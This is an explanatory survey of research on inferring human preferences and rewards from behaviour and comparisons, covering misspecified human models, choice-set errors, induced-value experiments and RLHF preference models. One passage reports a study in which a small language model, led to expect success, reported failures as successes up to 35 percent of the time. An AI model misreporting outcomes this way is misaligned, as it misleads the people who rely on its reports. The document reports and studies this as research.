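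The proof guaranteed success only after 260 forced failures, but in the simulations about 16 were enough to classify users with 95 percent accuracy when the observer could also make the user keep choosing the option. A gentler version, in which the option fails only when the user chooses it freely, took 27 rounds but subjected unbiased users to fewer forced failures, an average of 9.6 compared with 16.1 in the first version.

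These figures are for an extreme bias, however. By the paper's formula, the biased users at first perceived 99.97 percent of the trusted option's failures as successes. When that share started at about 89 percent, the gentler test failed to reach its target within 600 rounds, although the forced version needed only 24.

Forced failures also can't reveal some fixed biases. A user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure, so that v = 0, perceives a forced failure exactly as an unbiased user does. Forced successes might work better, since the biased user would overlook some of them. If v is above 0, forced failures affect the two users differently, but Biechy and colleagues have no result on how many an observer would need to tell them apart.

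### A language model in both roles

In an appendix, they tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as the observer. When it saw only the choices, its accuracy was between 48.8 and 50.7 percent. When it also saw which failures were forced, its accuracy after 256 rounds was 68 percent for the forced version of the test and 55 percent for the gentler one. The model's confidence scores were more useful than its yes-or-no answers. After 50 rounds of the forced version, it gave a biased user a higher score than an unbiased one 92 percent of the time. It had apparently detected the difference but set the cutoff between the groups in the wrong place.

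Biechy and colleagues then put the model in the user's position, led it to expect success, and recorded how often it reported a failure as a success. The rate peaked at 35 percent, when a track record had led the model to expect success with 83 percent probability. It always reported real successes correctly. They consider this close to their model of confirmation bias, but the formula they fitted gives only about 12 percent at that level of confidence. The bias is also far weaker than the ones their tests detected in simulation. A language model's misreports are hardly evidence about human perception.

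### Trying this on people

Biechy and colleagues don't recommend using their test as it stands. They expect that 16 failures in a row would frustrate people, erode their trust in the system or drive them away, and they think fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They would limit experiments to low-stakes settings where people have consented and can check the evidence against their beliefs for themselves.

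Even an accurate test would wrongly label many people. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are biased and the test is right 95 percent of the time in both groups. It would flag 95 biased users and 45 unbiased ones, so about a third of those flagged would be unbiased. With the gentler version, the 900 unbiased users would experience more than 8,600 forced failures in total.

Real people also have reasons to persist that the model leaves out. Someone with years of good experience of a restaurant is right to go back after a few bad meals. Someone else may go for the company and not mind the food much. The test assumes that a user is either unbiased or has confirmation bias, with the same initial beliefs either way, and that success means the same thing to everyone. It can work well when those assumptions hold, but a person who likes an option regardless of the outcome would behave just like the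 biased user, and forcing more failures wouldn't distinguish the two.

A less intrusive approach is to study many users who face the same options. The observer might then work out the real success rates from the whole group, classify most users without interfering, and test only the unclear cases. Biechy and colleagues suggest this as future work but warn that it requires limits on how users' environments can differ. Otherwise, a biased population could look just like an unbiased one in different circumstances.

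## Slightly wrong models of the human

Most methods of inferring what people want rely on a model of how they act, and no such model will be exactly right. Chan and colleagues found in simulation that a wrong model can leave a learner worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour. If slight errors in the model do only slight harm, better models of people will steadily improve what machines learn about their values, but if slight errors can ruin the inference, even a very accurate model may not be enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one theorem supporting each possibility and then ran experiments to see which better describes ordinary biases.

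### A small error with a large effect

They measure a model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's behaviour, which is the average of ln(p/q) over the person's actions, where p is the true probability of an action and q is the probability the model gives it. A perfect model has a divergence of 0. If Mara takes fruit on two days in three and a model predicts 73 percent of days, the divergence is about 0.01.

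The learner picks the reward function that makes the observed actions most probable under its model of the human. Theorem 2 covers environments where actions vary continuously, such as pressing a pedal harder or softer. For any model and any record of behaviour, a person could match the model as closely as we like and still have a reward function far from the one the learner infers.

Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who picks a number a between 0 and 1. The reward is a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ), and the learner wants to find θ. The reward is higher for small numbers when θ is near 0 and for large numbers when θ is near 1. The learner assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, which is true with one exception. If θ is below 0.001, the person is about a billion times more likely than the learner's model predicts to pick a number in one tiny interval, say around 0.99.

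If this interval is a trillionth wide, the person picks a number in it only about once in 1,700 tries, and the divergence is again about 0.01. But a learner that sees only that one choice will infer that θ is close to 1 when it is really close to 0. (The paper places the choice at exactly 1, where the formula gives a reward of 0 for every θ, so the example needs a nearby number such as 0.99.)

The theorem excludes ordinary bad luck by requiring every observed action to be the person's most likely one. In this example, no exact number is more likely than 0.99, although the person nearly always picks something else. A thousand more choices would correct the learner. The theorem also applies to long records, but only if a new person is invented for each record, with a narrow spike of probability at every observed action. The paper also slightly overstates the size of the error. It gives the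 squared error as more than half of the largest possible value, but if the learner settles on the middle of the range, the truth is at most half the range away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum.

Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, which seems right, because nobody's biases depend on which of their actions a researcher recorded.

### When the harm has a limit

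Theorem 3 gives a limit on the error:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

Here the divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters. The number c comes from strong log-concavity, which requires that for every action, the curve of its log probability against θ bends downwards everywhere by at least c. The curve can therefore have only one peak.

In the proof for unlimited data, each candidate θ's score is the average log probability that the model gives to the person's actions. The true θ scores lower than a perfect model would, by exactly the divergence. The learner's top-scoring candidate can't beat a perfect model, so it beats the true θ by at most the divergence. If the true θ is at distance d from the top-scoring candidate, log-concavity means it scores at least (c/2)d² lower, so (c/2)d² can't exceed the divergence.

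In Mara's case, let θ be the value of the fruit day minus the value of the cake day. The true value of θ is 1, but an unmodelled bias makes her choose fruit two-thirds of the time instead of 73 percent. The learner therefore infers that θ is 0.69, an error of 0.31. If θ is known to lie between −1 and 1, then c is about 0.2 and the theorem limits the error to 0.32. If θ could lie between −4 and 4, c falls to 0.018, because Mara's choices hardly change with θ once she is nearly certain to pick one dessert. The limit is then 1.1, which is too loose to tell which dessert she prefers.

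Log-concavity rules out actions that become less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues argue that this is natural, since raising the reward for chocolate never makes a chocolate lover switch to vanilla. But they also give a simple case where log-concavity fails, a three-by-three grid in which the value of moving up is θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A learner that sees the person move up can explain it well with two very different values of θ, and a small error in its model could make it switch from one to the other.

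### Grids, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues also derived limits on how far particular biases can move behaviour away from the model, but these are too loose to be useful, so the experiments matter more. With the values from their own grids, the limit for someone who misjudges the probabilities of where actions lead is 75,000 times the error in those probabilities.

The first experiments used three grids of 8 by 4 squares. A simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, with lava traps along the way. Moves went astray 30 percent of the time. The learner knew everything except the value of the goal. Some simulated people had an illusion of control and underestimated how often moves went astray. Others were short-sighted and gave later rewards too little weight. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally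 with the divergence, and small divergences led to small errors.

The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown θ was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and others had not finished learning to fly. The second group didn't improve while the learner watched, so learning from them was easier than the problem Abdel Sadek and colleagues study.

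For the last test, ten people played a version of the game with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. As the share of the human policy rose, the error in the pad's inferred position fell, with no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large error in the reward.

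This is encouraging, but the test was easier than it looks. The last model in the series was the human policy itself, so the error had to shrink by the end. Mixing in the human policy also helped long before that. Suppose it makes up just 10 percent of the model, and a player does something that the near-optimal policy never does. The model's probability for this action then comes entirely from the human policy, so the learner draws exactly the right conclusion from it. Psychologists can't improve a theory by mixing in the correct answer, and their new theories usually fix some errors while leaving or adding others.

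The human policy was also a single model fitted to pooled data from ten people, so the test couldn't show the effect of one person's quirks. The learner had only one number to find. Hong and colleagues assume throughout that the data would identify the true reward if the model of the human were right, and they name this as a limitation.

### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which kinds of error in its model of the human a learner is guaranteed to tolerate, given unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward function. The weaker of their two standards for success requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

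| The learner's model | People for whom it still finds the best policies | People for whom it still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | Only perfect planners who take every best action | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Anyone who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Boltzmann-rational people with any β |
| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | Maximum-entropy people with any amount of noise |

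The Boltzmann-rational model does fairly well by the weaker standard. It tolerates any bias as long as the person still chooses the best action more often than any other in every situation. Mara's short-sightedness doesn't meet this condition, because it makes her choose cake more often than fruit when fruit is better for her. Experimenters could check the condition in any task where they know the best action.

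None of the three models tolerates an error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of where actions lead. Skalse and Abate suspected that small errors of these kinds might do little damage, but they later proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that there is no such guarantee. The paper uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 if they rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. However small the error in the assumed discount factor, the inferred reward function can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one.

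Suppose Mara's discount factor is 0.5 but the learner assumes 0.51. It might infer that she values cake at 103, a sluggish afternoon at −200, fruit at 2 and an alert afternoon at 0. With a discount factor of 0.51, the cake day is worth 103 − 102 = 1 and the fruit day is worth 2, which perfectly fits her choice of fruit. With her real discount factor, the cake day is worth 103 − 100 = 3 and the fruit day is still worth 2, so a machine maximising this reward for her would serve cake.

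As with the cake that leaves people alert 1 percent of the time, the mistake happens only when rewards are enormous, so it couldn't happen if every reward had to lie between −10 and 10. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward functions may remove some of their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward function.

They also prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward is safe against small changes in the observed policy. If Mara's reward for fruit is 0.01 higher than her reward for cake, she takes fruit on 50.25 percent of days. If it is 0.01 lower, she takes fruit on 49.75 percent. These policies are so similar that even a learner with a perfect model would need tens of thousands of lunches to tell them apart, although the preferences behind them are opposite.

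Their general condition for safety is that the person acts exactly as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward function. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses such people, for example a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task. The learner inherits the demonstrator's mistake without magnifying it, but further demonstrations never remove it.

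### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye. The shopper didn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

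Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes across grids containing lava. They gave the robot the value of reaching the goal, but not the value of avoiding lava or the penalty for each step. For each kind of error about the available routes, they ran 24 cases and compared the robot's performance with that of a robot given the person's real options. The regret in the table is the difference between the two robots' performance, so a negative number means the error helped.

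| Did the person consider the best route? | The robot's list of options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 for every kind of error, because most errors didn't change the robot's choice of route. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases of very high regret, and the worst, at 24.7, accounts for half of it. These cases occur when the person picks the least bad of several poor routes, but the alternatives on the robot's list are all better. The robot then concludes that the person deliberately chose the worst route available, and infers that the person prefers long routes through lava.

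Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, because a long list is more likely to include something worse than what the person chose. This should prevent the worst reversals, but not the peanut error, which comes from a list that is too long. All the experiments were simulated, and most of the lists were random rather than based on what people tend to overlook.

Overlooking an option is a large departure from the model by Hong and colleagues' measure, though it may seem small. Suppose the cheap peanuts are worth 3 more to the shopper and β = 1. The model gives the flashy pack a probability of only 5 percent, so if the shopper always buys it, the divergence is about 3. That is 300 times the divergence in Mara's example, so Theorem 3 allows a large error here.

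### Do the results conflict?

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward function, leaving log-concavity largely unexamined and using an unsuitable distance between reward functions. But the theorems are consistent with each other. Potential shaping changes Mara's reward function without changing her behaviour, so the probability of her choices stays constant in that direction. With no downward curvature, c is 0 and Hong and colleagues' limit is infinite. The proof about wrong discount factors relies on this kind of change, so Theorem 3 gives no guarantee in the cases where Skalse and Abate find problems.

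The two distances also differ in which errors count as large. Here are two mistakes a learner could make about how much better fruit is for Mara.

| True gap | Inferred gap | Hong and colleagues' squared distance | Skalse and Abate's distance | Dessert served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 0 | fruit (right) |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 | cake (wrong) |

A learner makes the first mistake if it assumes β = 1 when Mara's β is 4. This is harmless if the machine only chooses desserts, but it matters if the machine must weigh dessert against something of known value, such as money. With the second mistake, Mara loses only 0.01 in value a day if β is 1. If she is much more erratic than the learner assumes, with β = 0.01, the same behaviour means fruit is worth 1 more to her, and her loss is 1 a day. Regret in a specified set of new environments would be a better measure than either distance.

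A reward function that is right almost everywhere can still be dangerous. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a machine that controls two railway switches. It agrees with people about three of the four settings, but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. If the machine optimises strongly, it will choose that setting. With many switches, one such disagreement would barely affect an average over all the settings. The example shows that such an error is possible, but not that learners tend to make it. Hong and colleagues don't try to limit regret because they accept that some environments can amplify small errors in a reward function.

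They do go too far in saying that, under their conditions, improving the model will always improve the inferred reward. Theorem 3 only gives an upper bound on the error, and the error can rise while the bound falls. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a small example in which the better model of behaviour is worse for inference. In a dessert version of that example, three diners prefer fruit, and two of them take fruit while one takes a bun. Six prefer cake, and four of them take cake while two take a bun. An accurate model gives everyone a one-third chance of taking the bun. A worse model raises this to two thirds for the cake lovers, which makes the observed choices a quarter as probable.

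Now suppose the learner wrongly assumes that the two groups are the same size. When someone takes a bun, the accurate model leaves the learner undecided, while the worse model favours cake by two to one, which happens to match the real proportion. The worse model gives the nine true preferences a joint probability of 15 percent, against 12.5 percent for the accurate one, because its error cancels the error in the prior. (The paper misprints the first figure, 4/27, as 8/81, which would reverse the result.) Using demonstrations from people with known rewards, Milli and Dragan also found that a model that predicted the demonstrations much better did not infer the rewards any better.

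### Recent evidence from people

The 2026 study of road games by Kim and colleagues is a partial test on human data. Their limited-foresight model predicted actions considerably better than the standard one, but the rewards inferred with the two models had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the street-crossing game and 0.86 in the driving game. Repeating the training with the same model gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 and 0.83 to 0.88, respectively. Changing the model therefore changed the rewards only a little more than repeating the training did.

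The inferred rewards don't seem to have been very sensitive to assumptions about foresight, but both models could share the same error. The games' published scoring rules would provide at least a rough check, since players presumably wanted points, but the main results compare the inferred rewards only with each other and with the players' actions.

Many real records also leave out information that the person had. A doctor may choose a treatment because of something that isn't in the patient's file, and the learner may wrongly attribute the choice to a preference. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how much information might be missing, and tests it on simulations and on treatment data from intensive care. Nobody knows the doctors' true reward function, so the hospital data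 can't show how far the inferred one is from it.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to reduce the mismatch by making people's choices fit the model. In one experiment, subjects saw the quantity that the model assumes people use to compare two options. The experimenters knew the true reward function, so they could check whether the inferred one led to near-optimal behaviour. Researchers could use similar interventions to vary the mismatch with real people, without mixing policies.

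None of these studies shows how often slightly wrong models cause serious harm when there are many rewards to infer. An easy first step would be to rerun Hong and colleagues' grids with 1, 5 and 20 unknown rewards, and measure regret in new grids. If even the worst regrets shrank steadily as the models improved, the cases that worry Skalse and Abate would be rare, at least for those biases. If some nearly accurate models still led to high regret with 20 unknown rewards, Hong and colleagues' original result would be largely due to having only one unknown reward.

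A human version would assign rewards to the players and compare theories of why they make mistakes, such as short-sightedness and misjudged gravity. The experimenters would fit each theory to one group of players and use it to infer another group's rewards. They would also have to run the same learner on simulated players who fit its model exactly. If regret were high for those players too, the cause would be ambiguity or a shortage of data rather than a wrong model of the human.

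## People who are given a reward to pursue

Experimenters don't know the rewards of real people, but they can give people a reward to pursue. The subjects' biases are then real, unlike the invented biases of simulated people. Experimenters explain a scoring rule to the subjects, record their choices, and give the choices to a learner that isn't given the rule. They then compare the reward it infers with the rule. Hong and colleagues' study of ten Lunar Lander players was a simple version of this, since all the players knew they were supposed to reach the pad.

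The method, called induced value, comes from economics, where Vernon Smith set out the theory in 1976. In a typical market experiment, he might tell a buyer that he will redeem a token for $5. If she buys it from a seller for $3.50, she keeps $1.50. She has no other reason to want the token, so Smith knows what it is worth to her. The method works only if she prefers more money to less, her pay depends on her choices, and the money outweighs anything else she cares about during the experiment, such as finishing quickly. These are assumptions about what people want, so Theorem 1 still applies. But for a short task with real money at stake, they are much safer than most such assumptions.

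### Two ways to judge a clip

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, used assigned rewards to study comparisons. When researchers train a simulated robot this way, people usually watch two short clips of its behaviour and say which is better. The standard model of their answers, called partial return, assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, they choose clip 1 with probability

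P = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)),

which is the Boltzmann formula for two options.

Knox and colleagues suspected that people judge the decisions in a clip rather than its rewards. One of their examples has a car speeding towards a brick wall, in a clip that stops just before the crash. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape costs anything within its clip, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash. Their alternative uses the regret of each clip, which in an environment without chance is

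regret = V(start) − [R + V(end)].

V is again the value of a state to a perfect planner. A clip that contains only best actions has zero regret. The regret model uses the same formula for P but replaces each clip's total with its negative regret.

Suppose Mara compares two clips that both end at the canteen counter, one of a person taking cake and one of a person taking fruit. Her own rewards are 3 for cake and 2 for fruit, so the partial return model predicts that she will choose the cake clip 73 percent of the time. The cake clip has a regret of 2 − [3 + ½ × (−4)] = 1 and the fruit clip has a regret of 0, so the regret model predicts that she will choose the fruit clip 73 percent of the time.

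If Mara judges by regret but the learner assumes partial return, the learner will infer that eating fruit is worth 1 more to her than eating cake, when it is worth 1 less. It will serve the right dessert in the old canteen, but will keep serving fruit once the cake that leaves people alert is introduced.

### What comparisons can identify

Knox and colleagues prove that if people follow the regret model, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips determine which policies are best. Clips with only best actions have a regret of 0 and all others have a positive regret, so the comparisons rank the zero-regret clips highest. Any reward function that reproduces the comparisons must rank the same clips highest, so it agrees with the true reward function about which actions are best.

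The proof assumes that people recognise a best action when they see one. This fixes the planner in advance, so the no-free-lunch result does not apply to the theorem. But if Mara were short-sighted, she would prefer the cake clip, and the learner would conclude that cake is best for her.

The partial return model also fixes the planner, but can still leave the best policy undetermined:

- If people never make random errors, their comparisons reveal only how they rank outcomes. Take a gamble that pays 11 or costs 10 with equal probability. It is worth accepting on average, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. In both cases people rank winning above declining and declining above losing.
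- If a task can end early, adding the same number to the reward for every step can change the best policy without affecting any comparison between clips of equal length. A van that loses 1 for each move hurries to its destination, while a van that gains 1 for each move avoids ever arriving.
- If each clip is a single step, the comparisons contain no information about how much later rewards count. Developers of language models usually treat a whole answer as one step. This hardly matters if the conversation ends there, but it would matter in a long task.

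In simulations with 100 random grids, each model learned from comparisons it had generated itself. With 30 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in 83 grids and the partial return model in 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91. Each model correctly described the simulated people it learned from, so the partial return model's disadvantage came from the information in the comparisons and how well the learner used it.

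### The delivery van

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 subjects online to find out which model fits real people, and taught them a game about a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick, and some squares contain a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1. After some practice rounds, the subjects compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each three moves long. The learner had to recover the values of six features of the game from the subjects' answers.

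The regret model fitted the answers better, with a log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted well, partly because subjects could answer "same", which neither model allows for. The regret model did about as well as a model that gave every observed choice a probability of 56 percent.

A more flexible model, which estimated how much weight subjects gave to each part of the regret formula, had a loss of 0.55. Subjects gave nearly as much weight to the van's prospects at the end of a clip as to the rewards within it, but only about half as much to its prospects at the start. They seem to have partly blamed the van for starting in a bad place.

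With several hundred comparisons or more, the rewards inferred with the regret and partial return models both led to near-optimal driving. With fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. But the partial return model did this well only because Knox and colleagues had collected extra data to help it. On a scale where 1 is optimal driving and 0 is random driving, the regret model scored 0.999 from the first 1,437 comparisons, while the partial return model scored −12.7.

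The cause was the ambiguity about adding a number to every step. In the first batch, the two clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the game ended, so it was impossible to tell from the comparisons whether moving costs money or earns it. Knox and colleagues then added pairs in which one clip ended sooner, and assumed that nothing after the end of the game has any value. When they removed just these pairs from the full dataset, the score fell back to −12.7. A proved ambiguity had ruined an inference from human data, and a few well-chosen comparisons fixed it. The fix depends on the added assumption, which could be wrong for a driver who values what they can do after the delivery.

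It is less certain how well the subjects adopted their assigned reward. Knox and colleagues discarded 93 of the 143 subjects: 58 who did badly on a test of the rules, and 35 others who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. This is a sensible way to remove people who weren't paying attention, but it also removes the people whose choices most clearly contradict the assigned reward. The study also didn't meet Smith's condition that pay should depend on choices, since every subject received $5 and the dollars in the game were only points.

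### Making people fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change people's choices instead of the model. They showed some groups each clip's total reward or its regret. They taught other groups to calculate one of these quantities and judge by it, with feedback on practice pairs. The mildest intervention changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage judgements by total reward, or which reflected better decision-making to encourage judgements by regret.

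They also trained some subjects on the van game and then tested them on a space game with different rewards. In another version of the van game, which had tunnels leading to a random exit, they also tried to steer subjects towards a variant of regret that gives credit for good luck, by asking which path the subjects would prefer to start with.

The table gives the percentage of choices that matched what a perfectly consistent follower of the target model would have chosen.

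| Intervention | Target model | Control group (%) | Intervention group (%) | Better rewards learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 48.6 | 75.3 | Yes |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 55.9 | 75.8 | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7 | 75.5 | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8 | 75.4 | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0 | 86.3 | Yes |
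| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9 | 72.6 | Yes |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8 | 65.2 | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9 | 68.7 | Yes |
| Changing the question, with tunnels | Regret with luck | 67.8 | 69.4 | Yes |
| Changing the question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9 | 61.2 | Mixed |

Displaying the quantity had a large effect, but it is no use outside the laboratory because the experimenters have to know the reward already. Training worked well for partial return, even in a new game. The effect of the question was smaller, and for regret it went slightly the wrong way. (The paper's summary marks that result as a change in the intended direction, but the percentages show a small fall.)

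In all four control groups that played games without chance, regret fitted the subjects' choices 7 to 15 percentage points better than partial return did. This supports the main finding of the 2022 study and explains why there was less room to move people towards regret.

The smaller differences in the table are hard to trust. Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the display experiment, which had about 40 per group. The significance tests treat every comparison as a separate observation, although each person supplied up to 50 of them, so a few unusual people could account for a difference of six or seven points. In the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded nine of the 19 people in the control group and the same number from the 19 in the partial return group, but only one of 11 in the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than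 their training.

### Answering the theorem or changing the person

Training gets around the no-free-lunch theorem by giving people a planner that the learner knows, at least for the length of the experiment. This makes an otherwise false assumption roughly true.

But even when the planner is known, learning can fail if the model leaves the best policy undetermined. Training people to judge by partial return made their choices fit that model much better, yet those choices produced worse learned rewards than the control group's did. The likely cause is again the shortage of pairs in which one clip reaches the destination early. When the experimenters added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind, the learned rewards improved. Oddly, a learner that assumed partial return did better with choices from people trained to judge by regret. As in the example of Mara's two clips, it may have mistaken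 the quality of each decision for its reward, an error that does no harm until the environment changes.

The trained choices also may not express people's own judgement. People rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 4.2 for those trained on partial return and 6.3 for those trained on regret. Many in the partial return group were apparently applying a rule that they didn't think picked out the better path. This is harmless in a game about a van, where the right answer is on record. But if experimenters trained Mara to judge her lunches by immediate outcomes, she would choose the cake clip, and the learner would need to avoid treating that choice as her considered opinion.

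Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their interventions change how people express a reward, not the reward itself. Their case is good because they assigned the reward and tested whether subjects understood it. With Mara's own values, nobody could tell whether training had made her answers more accurate or changed what she wanted. Asking her which choice reflects better decision-making seems less intrusive than teaching her a rule. The standard of good decisions is then her own, though the learner still needs the normative assumption that it is the right one to use.

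### Scripted raters and real ones

Most research on learning from comparisons doesn't use human subjects. Instead, a script compares the true rewards of two clips and picks the clip with the higher reward. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), whose count showed how rarely researchers test their algorithms on outsiders, argue in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that such tests are essential. But scripts are so convenient that their own main experiments also use them, testing their method with four algorithms on nine robot tasks. They then ran a study with 16 people.

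The script is a model of the human, usually the partial return model that fitted the van subjects poorly. The B-Pref benchmark adds deliberate mistakes to scripted answers. If the learner assumes the same model as the script, the test can't show what happens when people judge in some other way.

Studies that directly compare teaching by people and by scripts have had mixed results. In the 2017 work that popularised learning from comparisons, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on answers from both. The script's answers usually worked as well as people's or somewhat better. People did better at teaching a four-legged robot to move, apparently because the researchers had asked them to favour clips in which it stood upright.

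In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues collected answers from a crowd about a simulated robot that was learning to stand, walk and run. The robot performed better with human answers early in training and with scripted answers late in training. The resulting robots could perform about equally well even when people and the script didn't agree closely. Using only the pairs on which the human raters agreed with each other made no meaningful difference.

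The rate of agreement is therefore a poor guide to how well the learned reward will work. A script and a person could disagree on a third of pairs without harming the learned reward if the two clips in each of those pairs were almost equally good. They could also agree on 99 percent of pairs but disagree about the one kind of clip that shows whether moving costs money, in which case the learned reward could get that cost wrong.

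In a study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people gave ratings rather than comparisons. They watched a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both, and chose their own rating scales of four to 12 levels. In the arm task, rewards learned from human ratings worked only slightly worse than rewards learned from scripted ratings.

The learner's assumptions about the ratings mattered more. An older method assumes that each level covers a fixed range of total reward, while the paper's new method uses only the order of the levels. With the same human ratings, the hopping robot averaged 1,410 points under the new method and 724 under the old one. People use rating scales so differently that the new method's weaker assumption is probably much closer to the truth.

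The experimenters had also told the raters what to look for. In the arm task, for example, raters were told to favor slow, controlled movement over fast movement, and staying near the target over touching it and leaving. Some of the differences between the ratings and the built-in reward may come from these instructions rather than from the raters' own preferences.

### What an assigned reward leaves out

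Subjects may bring their own aims into the experiment. Someone who hates hurting animals might treat hitting a sheep as worse than a $50 loss. If the learner inferred a penalty of $70, the experimenters would record an error of $20, even though the learner might be right about this person. Others may want to finish quickly, or to influence the system they are training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite Treiman and colleagues, who found that people often change their answers when they believe a machine will learn from them.

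Raters can also understand the reward perfectly and still judge a clip differently because of what they expect to happen next. A van that stops beside a sheep is in no danger if an expert is driving. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. The regret model assumes the driving will be perfect after the clip ends. If a rater expects clumsy driving, the learner may mistake this pessimism for a stronger dislike of sheep.

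Paying people according to their choices would reduce some of these problems. An experimenter could train a van on each subject's answers and pay the subject a share of what it earned. If these subjects fitted the regret model no better than subjects paid a flat $5, carelessness would be a less likely explanation for the poor fit in the 2022 study.

Even a perfectly motivated subject is following a rule that someone else wrote. The van's reward function is explicit and consistent, and subjects can memorise its six numbers. Mara's values may be vague or conflicting, and she may not have settled some of them until someone asks. Her mistakes may also be different, since a person can add up the van's costs without error and still ignore how eating cake now will affect her afternoon.

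Assigned rewards are better suited to studying planners than to studying values. Experimenters can estimate someone's biases in one game, use that estimate to infer the person's reward in a second game, and check the inference against the reward they assigned. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' study gives some reason to hope this will work, because the regret model fitted untrained people about equally well in two games with different rewards. Experimenters can't make the same check when they infer what a person values in their own life, because nobody assigned the reward there.

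## Preference data and reward models from real use

When a reward model is trained on comparisons from the public, researchers have no assigned reward to check it against. They can still test the premises of some theorems by counting. For example, one theorem depends on how often majorities contradict each other.

Suppose Mara ranks three desserts, from best to worst, as fruit, cake, bun. Tom ranks them cake, bun, fruit, and Ines ranks them bun, fruit, cake. Two people prefer fruit to cake, two prefer cake to the bun, and two prefer the bun to fruit. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the French philosopher who described it in 1785. Each person's ranking is consistent, but no reward function can match all three majorities, because it would have to rate fruit above cake, cake above the bun, and the bun above fruit.

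### From one cycle to almost certain cycles

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that if there are no ties, a reward function can match every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Without cycles, the majorities rank the answers in a single order, and any reward function that follows this order matches them all. Any longer cycle contains three answers that form a cycle themselves, so checking every set of three answers is enough to rule out cycles.

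If three people rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Each person can have any of six rankings, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. The rankings of Mara, Tom and Ines produce a cycle no matter who holds which, and there are six ways to assign them. The three reversed rankings produce the opposite cycle in another six, so 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle.

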